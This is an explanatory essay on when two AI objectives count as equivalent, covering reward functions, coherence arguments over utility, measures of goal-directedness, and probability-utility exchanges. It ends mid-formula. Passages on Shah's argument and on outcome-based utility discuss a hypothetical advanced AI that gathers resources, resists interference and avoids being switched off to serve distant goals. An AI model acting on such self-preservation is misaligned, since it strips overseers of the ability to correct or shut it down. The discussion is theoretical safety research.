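# Can one objective be reinterpreted as another, and what that means for specifying AI goals

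## Rewards, policies and what it means for two objectives to be equivalent

An objective is a rule for scoring what an agent does. Economists, neuroscientists and AI designers all explain behaviour by the objective it serves, but they use different kinds of objective. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) compares economics, where an agent maximises a utility, with one school of theoretical neuroscience, where an agent acts to make certain predictions come true. Even descriptions this different can be interchangeable, in the sense that a formula converts one into the other without changing any of the agent's actions. How much such a conversion matters depends on what else it leaves unchanged.

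A delivery robot has three routes from its depot to a customer. Its designers gave the routes scores of 0, 1 and 2, and over many trips the robot takes the third about two times in three. An observer who sees the trips but not the scores can explain them in several ways. The robot may be saving time, if the third route is the fastest. It may favour smooth paving, or a road that passes a charging point. It may be heading for some other address with a faulty map. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination, and notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. All these explanations fit the trips so far, but they predict different behaviour once the city repaves the second route or moves the charging point. A claim that two of them are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in what respect they are equivalent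 and under which changes they would differ.

### Agents, rewards and values

The robot's environment consists of states (where it can be), actions (the moves it can make there) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking an action. Driving onto a bridge might take the robot to the far bank nine times in ten and otherwise leave it waiting at a barrier. If these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, the environment and its rewards together form a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by scoring what they do. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. At the depot, the robot's policy is to take the three routes with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A policy describes behaviour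 completely without specifying a goal.

The goal enters with the reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The score for a whole run is the discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for an agent that earns a single reward of 1 on arrival, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 is worth 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Murphy also reads the discount as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the task will end at the next step. An impatient agent in a stable world and a patient agent in a world that may stop at any moment thus obey the same formula, which is already a small case of one behaviour with two explanations.

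Because routes and policies involve chance, agents compare them by expected value, which is the sum of each possible value times its probability. The robot's expected reward is $0.09 \times 0 + 0.24 \times 1 + 0.67 \times 2 = 1.58$. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Here, the optimal policy is to always take the third route, which has an expected reward of 2, so the robot's policy is not optimal.

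A utility function is more general than a reward function, since it assigns a number to a whole outcome or history. For example, it might assign 1 to any day on which every parcel arrives and 0 to any other day. A robot that delivers every parcel on four days in five then has an expected utility of 0.8. The classical reason for using utility functions is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine restates. If an agent can compare any two gambles, has no cycles in its preferences, does not reverse them abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and does not change its mind when both gambles are mixed with the same third one, then it behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function $u$. The unit and zero point of $u$ are conventions, so $au + b$ serves equally well for any positive $a$ and any $b$, but the function is otherwise unique. The online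 textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to measuring mass, where the same chunk of iron is 2 in kilograms and about 4.41 in pounds.

Two further quantities measure randomness and difference. Entropy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

is zero for a robot that always takes the same route and largest, at 1.10 with natural logarithms, for one that picks among three routes evenly. The delivery robot's entropy is 0.83. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

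$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

measures how far a distribution $p$ is from another, $q$, and is zero only when they are the same. From the robot's policy to an even choice it is 0.27. In the opposite direction it is 0.31, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

With these in hand, the robot's habits have an exact description. A soft-optimal policy picks better actions more often, according to

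$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\beta)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $\beta$ sets how random the choice is. (Some papers use the same letter for the reciprocal.) With $\beta = 1$ and values 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which is what the robot does.

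Such a policy looks like a flawed attempt to maximise reward, but it exactly maximises expected reward plus $\beta$ times entropy. On that measure the robot scores $1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41$, against 2 for always taking the third route and 2.10 for choosing evenly. The KL-regularised objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, here the even choice. Every policy scores 1.10 less on this objective, so the robot's policy still scores highest, at 1.31. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two policies for tasks with several steps. In the Boltzmann-rational policy, the values $Q$ are calculated assuming optimal choices later on, while in the maximal causal entropy policy they take into account the agent's own later randomness. The two policies coincide for a single choice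 of route.

### Four grades of equivalence

The weakest useful claim is equivalence in one environment, which means that two objectives have the same optimal policies in that environment. Suppose an agent must choose one of three routes. An objective that scores the routes 0, 1 and 2 is equivalent in this sense to one that scores them 1, 0 and 2, because the third route is best under both. It is not equivalent to one that scores them 2, 1 and 0, because that objective makes the first route best.

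Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking of policies if the task's length is fixed, but can change it if the agent can influence the length. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, gives the reason: if a task lasts $T$ steps, adding $C$ to each reward adds $T \cdot C$ to the total. If $T$ is fixed at 20, a constant of 2 raises every policy's total by 40 and changes no comparison. If the agent can influence $T$, a positive constant rewards it for taking longer. Suppose the robot loses 1 for each step until it delivers, so that a five-step trip scores −5 and an eight-step detour scores −8. Adding 2 per step changes the scores to +5 and +8. The detour now scores higher than the shorter trip, and circling the block forever scores higher than both.

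In an endless task with discounting, however, a constant is again harmless because it adds the same amount, $C/(1-\gamma)$, to the value of every policy. When $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 times $C$. The two results are consistent. As Murphy describes, a task that ends is usually fitted into the endless format by sending the agent into a terminal state that yields zero reward ever after. The ranking of policies stays the same if the constant applies in that state too, but it can change if the constant applies only while the task is running, because the agent then stops receiving it on finishing.

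Two objectives are equivalent in ranking when they put all policies, including bad ones, in the same order in a given setting. This is stronger than agreeing on the optimal policies. Doubling the reward preserves the ranking because it doubles every policy's expected return. The scores 0, 1, 2 and 1, 0, 2 are not equivalent in this sense, because they disagree about which of the first two routes is worse. The scores 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1.9, 2 put the three routes in the same order but still rank some policies differently. A policy that takes the third route three times in four and the first route otherwise earns 1.5 on average under both sets, while always taking the second route earns 1 under the first set and 1.9 under the second. Ranking every policy, including mixtures, fixes the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, much as preferences over gambles do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's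 theorem. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except the one with a single state and two actions, two objectives can agree on the optimal policies and still rank other policies differently.

Doubling the scores changes how a soft-optimal agent behaves. With scores of 0, 2 and 4 and $\beta$ still at 1, the robot takes the third route 87% of the time, up from 67%. The agent's full objective also includes an entropy term, so doubling only the scores gives them more weight relative to entropy. Doubling $\beta$ as well restores the old behaviour exactly. Positive scaling does not change the optimal policies or the ranking by expected reward, but it leaves a soft-optimal agent's behaviour unchanged only if $\beta$ is scaled by the same factor.

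To be equivalent in all environments, two objectives must have the same optimal policies however the setting changes, within stated limits. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) fixes the states, actions and discount factor, and lets the starting point and transition probabilities vary freely. Under these conditions, doubling a reward produces an equivalent one. So does adding a constant at every step of a discounted endless task, or applying any of a wider family of adjustments called reward shaping.

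Two objectives can fail to be equivalent yet agree while an option is unavailable. Suppose scaffolding blocks the third of three routes. A robot that scores the routes 0, 1, 2 and a robot that scores them 0, 2, 1 will both take the second. They also rank all the available policies alike, since each policy is now only a split between the first two routes, and both robots prefer more of the second. When the scaffolding comes down, the robot with scores of 0, 1, 2 will switch to the third route, while the other will stay with the second. Gleave and colleagues give the reverse case, where losing an option reveals the disagreement. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but a system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system chooses A, as the user would wish, but if A becomes unavailable it chooses C, the user's least favourite.

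Two objectives that rank policies identically can stop doing so even when every road stays open. Suppose the third route crosses a bridge that is clear half the time. One reward function gives 4 for a clear bridge and 0 for a jam, and another gives 2 in both cases. The average is 2 under each, so every policy has the same expected return under both. If the bridge becomes jammed nine times in ten, the average under the first function drops to 0.4 and the second route, worth 1, becomes the better choice. Under the constant reward, the third route is still worth 2 and remains the better choice. Because the usual methods of inferring rewards from behaviour cannot tell such a pair apart, Skalse and Abate find that these methods carry no guarantee once the transition probabilities differ at all from those of the original setting.

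The last grade, equivalence of mechanism, holds when two descriptions correspond to the same computation inside the agent. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, allow for this grade by borrowing a distinction from linguistics. They treat a goal's meaning as the order it imposes on policies, and its form as the way the agent represents it. Goals with the same meaning can have different forms, just as an active and a passive sentence can report the same event. A route planner's scores in minutes saved and in seconds saved are equivalent in mechanism because they describe one calculation in two units. A planner that stores the average future reward of each route is not equivalent in mechanism to one that stores the full distribution of possible future rewards, though the two can order all policies identically. Abel and Ho report that the fuller representation can help an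 agent generalise.

Behaviour gives some evidence about mechanism. Abel and Ho describe reward devaluation experiments, in which an experimenter stops an outcome from being rewarding, for instance by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot probably represents the water as a goal, and one that keeps running there has a habit. These experiments change the environment so that the two explanations predict different actions. But a robot with a table of the correct route for every possible map would pass every such test without comparing any scores.

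### Which grade a purpose needs

An operator who wants to predict where the robot will be tomorrow, on the same map, can use any goal that fits its behaviour. The forecast is just as good if the observer thinks the robot seeks smooth paving when it actually seeks speed. Predicting behaviour after a change requires more, as Levine illustrates with a thermostat. "It keeps the room warm" and "it switches its output on when the room is cold" are interchangeable descriptions while the output runs to a heater. If the output is wired to an air conditioner instead, only the second description correctly predicts that the thermostat will chill a cold room and keep chilling it as the temperature falls.

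Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that how an objective ranks suboptimal policies matters in practice, because learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy. An objective that agrees with the intended one only about the optimum gives no assurance about the policy they reach instead. Even two objectives that rank all policies the same way can produce different results in training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that reward shaping preserves the order of policies but often speeds up learning, and changes which policies an agent tends to have after a fixed number of updates.

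These distinctions matter for three practical questions. The first is how much we can learn about a reward function from what a person or machine does, which is the problem of reward inference. Even unlimited observation may only narrow the reward to a set of candidates, which is called partial identifiability, and what matters then is whether the candidates agree in the setting where someone will use them. The second is what we mean when we attribute a particular goal to a trained system. The claim may be only a convenient summary of past behaviour, or it may imply predictions about new conditions or the system's internals, which require more evidence. The third is whether it matters which of two goal specifications designers choose for an AI system if the two are equivalent on paper, given that the designers will have to train the system, correct it, and use it in places they did not foresee.

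## Whether every behaviour maximises some goal

The delivery robot's trips fit several goals that a designer might plausibly have had in mind. If implausible goals count as well, every behaviour fits at least one. Let $h$ be a complete history, which lists everything an agent observes and does from start to finish, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if each action in } h \text{ is the one the agent would take at that point,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

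An agent that follows its own policy scores 1 every time. No policy can score more, so the agent's policy is optimal for $U$. The proof requires only that the agent has a policy, so it applies to a stone as well as to a chess champion.

A common variant awards a point for each action that matches the policy instead of judging the whole history. This can fail if the agent can affect how long a run lasts. Suppose a robot's policy is to drive off a pier at its third step, which ends the run with 3 points. A robot that brakes at the third step and then follows the policy for the rest of a 100-step run gets 99 points. Awarding nothing after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because the braking robot then gets only 2.

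Random policies need a different construction. A mixture of two actions never has a higher expected utility than the better of the two, so flipping a coin between them is optimal only if they are worth the same, and then always choosing one of them is optimal too. Adding an entropy bonus, weighted by $\beta$, to the objective can make a random policy the only optimum. If each action earns a reward of $\beta \log \pi(a \mid h)$, the optimal policy under this objective (the soft-optimal policy) is exactly $\pi$, provided that $\pi$ gives every action some chance. For the delivery robot, with $\beta = 1$, the rewards for the three routes are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which are the designers' scores of 0, 1 and 2 lowered by a constant 2.41. But the same method would also produce rewards for a robot whose designers had never scored anything, so finding such rewards is no evidence that a robot has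 a goal.

A creature that lies on the ground and twitches at random maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. If it breaks down at noon, it maximises a function that assigns 1 to breaking down at noon. A creature trying to twitch as often as possible might look the same all morning, but it would behave differently when its battery ran low, because it could not twitch with a dead battery. An observer can't use the function fitted to the random twitches to make this kind of prediction, because writing down its values for the afternoon requires already knowing what the creature will do then.

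### Shah's argument and the replies to it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction against the argument that a superintelligent system would gather resources and resist interference because it would maximise expected utility. In this argument, the system would maximise expected utility because it would be rational and so satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

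The construction proves the first premise, as long as utility functions can be defined over whole histories. It is consistent with the axioms, most of which concern gambles. In a world without chance, they require little more than a ranking without cycles, so an observer can always put the history that happened at the top.

The second premise rests on intuition. Besides the twitching robot, Shah's examples include an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes Shah's notion of goal-directedness to involve behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources, which neither agent does. If someone insisted on calling the twitching goal-directed too, the term would cover all behaviour, and since not all behaviour is dangerous, calling an agent goal-directed would not imply that it is dangerous.

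The argument is valid, but it shows only that the axioms do not determine whether advanced AI will have goals. In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah agrees on balance that a superintelligent system would care about something, but considers this an assumption that needs its own support.

Vanessa Kosoy's review of Shah's essay accepts its logic but disputes its account of what coherence arguments claim. These arguments hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values. Kosoy reads them as having always been conditional: if an agent has goals, expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. Shah accepts this conditional claim. Kosoy adds that it is nearly empty without some restriction on the utility function, and concludes that researchers should look for better starting assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This conclusion proposes a research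 programme more than it rebuts Shah, and Shah's argument is a reason to pursue that programme.

Ronny Fernandez tried to restrict which systems count as goal-directed by asking how best to predict them. A program that predicts the twitching robot only has to print "twitch" over and over. A program that models the universe and works out which movement best serves a utility function constructed to fit the robot's behaviour would be longer and no more accurate. A chess program, however, is far easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer's best way of predicting it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser, and that it is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it that way.

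These are two different tests. The first depends on what the observer knows. Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, which is no reason to fear the laptop. The second depends on the programming language, although a change of language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount. That guarantee means little for a short record of behaviour, where the fixed amount can exceed the whole difference between the two programs. Still, the test gives sensible verdicts in clear cases. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that finds anything blue and shoots it with a laser. Attributing a goal to it, with added exceptions for holograms and the like, is compared there to overfitting a curve, because the program itself already accounts for everything the machine does. (A preference for simplicity does not pick out one set of values once the observer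 allows for irrationality, as *Policy Alignment* points out.)

Grace replies that Shah's argument concerns logical implication, whereas a forecast needs probabilities. Coherence might rule out no behaviour and still make some behaviours much more likely. Grace also argues that an observer's ability to rationalise some behaviour does not make the agent coherent, because coherence is a relation between what an agent does and the preferences and beliefs it actually has. Grace imagines two parked cars, one with a couple enjoying the rest and the other with a couple arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are doing the same thing, but the second will probably drive off once the argument ends.

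The twitching creature might be like the second car. If conflicting urges cause its twitches, and it can notice and resolve the conflict, then it has a reason to change, even though some utility function fits everything it has done so far. Grace gives a more practical example, in which an assistant program buys a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to \$7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts a \$1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays \$6 for a membership that excludes the classes it paid extra for. If the program wants a good membership and wants to save money, but weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, though it may instead have wanted exactly this sequence. Grace expects that a system which removes such conflicts will usually end up with a less wasteful version of its old aims, rather than a desire for some exact sequence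 of purchases, and so will look more goal-directed.

The strength of this pressure is unknown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates it with someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. They will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original apple and less money. For the loss to change an agent, the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, see the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. Grace notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. In their exchange, Grace and Shah largely agreed that coherence might turn a system that weakly has goals into one that pursues them consistently. Coherence does not explain how an intelligent system comes to have goals at all.

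Richard Ngo thought the reply skipped a more basic step, which is to explain what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but a footnote to the essay tentatively identifies a preference by its tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection with real health, but nobody understands that connection well. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a real-world theory of health points would be a triumph for doctors deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would still be a poor guide to building an artificial liver. Both points seem right, because a utility function may summarise an agent's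 choices very well and still be nearly useless for describing its parts. This is the difference between equivalence of ranking and equivalence of mechanism.

Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the arguments, that the theorems they rely on do not exist. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems said to show that any agent which does not maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies, and it takes as an axiom that preferences are complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, which prefers neither and would still prefer neither if someone added a dollar to the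 egg. An exactly indifferent agent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

Such an agent might trade the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. It can avoid every trap of this kind by refusing any option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Following this rule never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it can foresee both the trades on offer and its own later choices. The rule makes its choices depend on the past. After giving up the egg and dollar for the album, it will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone, though it might have accepted that trade if it had started with the album.

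Thornley holds that no utility function represents this agent, while Shah holds that every agent maximises one. Both are right, because Thornley means a function over the items and Shah means a function over whole histories. No assignment of numbers to the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album fits the agent's preferences, because the album would have to equal both of the others, and the egg with a dollar is worth more than the egg alone. A function over whole histories can easily fit the agent's actions, since it can score the same egg differently depending on what came before.

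### Utility that depends only on outcomes

Suppose a utility function can depend on the state of the world but not on the agent's actions. A robot can stay where it is or move between the depot and a customer, and the utility of each step depends only on where the robot is. Shuttling back and forth forever is optimal only if both places have the same utility, because otherwise the robot would do better to stay at the one with higher utility. But if both have the same utility, every policy is optimal, so we can't use the goal to predict what the robot will do.

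This restriction is easy to evade. If the robot has an odometer and utility may depend on the reading, then shuttling can be interpreted as maximising mileage. More generally, the old construction works again whenever the description of the world is detailed enough to contain a record of the past. The restriction therefore rules out behaviour only when states are coarse, as when an observer counts delivered parcels and ignores tyre marks. Even then, a single run is weak evidence of a goal, because the robot may have wanted whatever final state it reached. An observer learns more by starting the robot in different places or blocking its route, and seeing whether it still ends up in the same state.

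It also matters how far ahead the goal lies. If all that matters is where the parcels are at the end of the month, every pattern of twitching today that leaves the parcels unaffected is equally good. A charged battery does affect the parcels, and it would affect most other things the robot might want a month from now. A competent agent with a distant goal therefore has reason to keep its battery charged and to avoid being switched off. The worry about advanced AI depends on the assumption that the utility function is about distant outcomes like these, which the axioms do not imply.

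Training might discourage AI systems from going in circles, because developers often grade them on results and a system that spent its effort this way would get poor grades. This is a good argument, but it is about how people build AI rather than what rationality requires, so it depends on what the training rewards and what the system learns from it. Selection by results can also be slow. Suppose the pupils in a classroom stock market care only about making prices display their favourite numbers, which creates easy profits for anyone who wants them. The pupils will eventually run out of play money and leave the trading to others, but no theorem about utility implies that they must want to be rich before then.

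### Finer descriptions of outcomes

Decision theorists had met this problem earlier, when they defended their axioms against apparent counterexamples. In one example, from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. The cycle disappears if "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down a mountaineering trip" are treated as different outcomes, because Maurice can then rank all four options consistently.

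The same kind of reinterpretation works for independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Let $u(x)$ be the utility of \$$x$ million, with $u(0) = 0$. The first preference requires $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$ and the second requires the reverse. But perhaps people who get nothing after turning down a certain \$1 million feel a regret that they wouldn't feel after losing the other gambles. If $u(1) = 1$, $u(5) = 1.2$ and getting nothing with regret has utility −2, the first comparison becomes 0.11 against $0.12 - 0.02 = 0.10$ and the second is still 0.11 against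 0.12, so both choices maximise expected utility.

Maurice's cowardice and the gambler's regret are believable distinctions, but the method works equally well with unbelievable ones. If "an apple on Tuesday after refusing a pear" may always count as a separate outcome, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity, and repeated redescription leads to the function that scores whole histories. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, used this to challenge the moderate Humean view that any preferences are rationally acceptable as long as they are coherent. Coherence excludes nothing until someone limits the redescriptions, and Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which moderate Humeans had hoped to avoid.

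Other limits depend on facts about the agent. Philip Pettit separates outcomes only if they differ in a property the agent cares about. James Dreier suggests asking people whether they had the finer distinction in mind when they chose. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018), a reply to Broome, similarly argues that standard decision theory presupposes a description that captures whatever is relevant to the agent, and so provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. Like Grace's appeal to a creature's actual preferences, all of these proposals need information that the choices themselves do not contain.

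Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, tested redescription on the Allais paradox, the Ellsberg paradox and an objection from Amartya Sen. In the Ellsberg paradox, people favour bets with known odds over bets with unknown ones. Sen objects to the idea that choices from larger menus follow from preferences between pairs. For example, a polite guest may take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one. Baccelli and Mongin find that redescription tends to be trivial, incomplete and cut off from the methods of decision theory, and that the limits philosophers place on it do not fix these faults. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still prefer to keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he grants that defining utility over material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient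 for some applications.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

If every behaviour has some description in terms of goals, one can still ask how good that description is compared with its rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison by Bayes' rule. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a planner that pursues it, usually successfully. The observer averages over many possible devices to get $M_d$, the probability of the observed actions if the system is a device, and over many possible goals to get $M_g$, the probability if it is an agent. With equal odds at the start,

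$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

One test compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on the contents of the cell ahead and the previous move. An agent heads for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the negative log-probability (lower is better) was 18.01 under the device description and 37.48 under the agent description, which favours the device by more than 200 million to one. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the figures were 18.16 for a device and 11.31 for an agent, which favours the agent by about 940 to one.

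The method gave a probability of 0.92 that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps, much like the twitching creature, was a device. The device description scored 141.64 and the agent description 144.11, where lower is better. Both did worse than guessing evenly among the four moves, which would have scored 138.6, but the probability rests on the assumption that one of them is right.

The observer's assumptions can also change whether something is classed as an agent or a device. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for a different one. When agents were assumed to keep a single goal throughout, the device description won, 64.5 to 92.1 (lower is better). When agents were allowed to change their minds, the agent description won with a score of 30.3. Widening the set of devices creates a subtler problem. If it includes every computable rule, weighted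 by the length of its program, then it also includes programs made of a planner and a goal, so a device can imitate any agent with only a bounded extra penalty. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well, but this would penalise devices for planning, and not agents, so heavily that everything may look like an agent. They propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. That may be sensible, but the observer still chooses how heavily to penalise goals.

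MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the contest between two descriptions with a single score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Take a utility function and consider the soft-optimal policies for it at every level of competence, from random to perfect. Find the one that best predicts what the system does, and measure how far it improves on an even guess. For one decision among $n$ actions, the score is

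$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right] - \log\frac{1}{n},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy. Here a larger $\beta$ means a more competent agent, the reverse of the convention used so far, and a negative $\beta$ describes an agent that does its best to fail.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Obtaining the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its expected log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. An even guess gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The delivery robot, scored on the value of its routes, gets $1.10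 - 0.83 = 0.27$, which equals the KL divergence between its policy and an even choice.

The score avoids some of the earlier difficulties. Doubling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, because the fitted $\beta$ halves. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if actions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also show a goal for tomorrow, so an observer does not have to wait until next week to detect goal-directed behaviour.

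An observer who does not know a system's utility function can score the system against a whole class of functions and take the highest score. The triviality problem returns if the class includes functions of the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose target variables that exclude the actions, and they mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative. For example, a creature whose fixed routine of twitches never moves it scores zero if the target is its position, but gets the maximum if the target is the twitches themselves. The score will be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal actually concerns.

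Behaviour directed at a well-chosen target can still fit more than one goal. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the region that counted as success from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because success had become easier and was therefore weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. Its highest score over all functions of position stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest winning squares and so seemed to pursue only those. The two goals would lead to different behaviour if someone walled off the nearest squares, but the score covers only the conditions in which the observer measured it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

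## Exchanging beliefs, values and attitudes to risk

The delivery robot keeps avoiding a bridge by taking a detour, which it counts as a loss of 0.8. It may expect a jam on the bridge one time in ten and count a jam as a loss of 10, or it may expect a jam half the time and count it as a loss of 2. Either way, the expected loss from crossing the bridge is 1, which is more than 0.8, so both explanations fit the detour. Most attempts to infer a goal from behaviour, including the scores for goal-directedness, take the agent's beliefs as given. When the beliefs are also unknown, choices determine only a combination of probability and utility.

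More evidence can make these two robots choose differently. If a radio report convinces both that the bridge is jammed, only the one that counts a jam as a loss of 10 will accept a detour that counts as a loss of 5. But some exchanges of probability for utility leave every choice the same, however many options the agent has.

### Trading probability against utility

Suppose an option leads to outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that outcome has utility $u_i$, so the option's expected utility is $E = \sum_i p_i u_i$. Take a straight-line function $g(u) = a + bu$, with $a$ positive, that stays above zero at every utility the agent can get. Then replace the probabilities and utilities by

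$$p_i' = \frac{g(u_i)\,p_i}{\sum_j g(u_j)\,p_j}, \qquad u_i' = \frac{u_i}{g(u_i)}.$$

When these are multiplied, the two factors of $g(u_i)$ cancel and leave $E$ on top. The denominator is the average of $a + bu$, which is $a + bE$. The new expected utility is therefore

$$E' = \frac{E}{a + bE}.$$

The slope of $E'$ as a function of $E$, $a/(a+bE)^2$, is positive, so an option with a higher $E$ always has a higher $E'$. The exchange works because $g$ is a straight line. If $g$ were curved, its average would depend on more than $E$, and the ranking of the options could change. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) give the exchange in this form in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*.

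Let $g(u) = 1 + u$, and suppose an agent must choose between a 60% chance of utility 1 (otherwise 0) and a sure 0.5. It takes the gamble, since 0.6 > 0.5. The exchange produces a second agent, for which winning has utility $1/2$ and probability $1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75$, while the sure option has utility $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. The gamble is now worth 0.375, still above 0.33. The second agent values the prize at only one and a half times the sure option, compared with twice for the first, so it needs better odds before it will gamble, but it also believes its odds are better. The first agent gambles when its probability of winning is above $1/2$ and the second when its probability is above $2/3$, and the exchange turns a probability of $1/2$ into exactly $2/3$.

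The two descriptions give the same ranking, yet neither utility function is a rescaling of the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows only rescaling because it treats the probabilities as known.

The formula renormalises each option separately, so it can give the same fact different probabilities under different options, even when the choice doesn't affect that fact. Suppose the agent can bet on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, and winning has utility 1. After the exchange, heads has a probability of two thirds if the agent bets on heads and one third if it bets on tails.

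### Jeffrey, Bolker and the rotation of preferences

The exchange comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorems behind it. In Jeffrey's theory an agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", whereas in most decision theories it ranks gambles, which attach prizes to events. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is.

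Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, states the conditions under which probabilities and utilities exist for Jeffrey's theory, and how far preferences determine them. Any new utility of the form

$$u' = \frac{ku + l}{bu + a}, \qquad ka - lb > 0,$$

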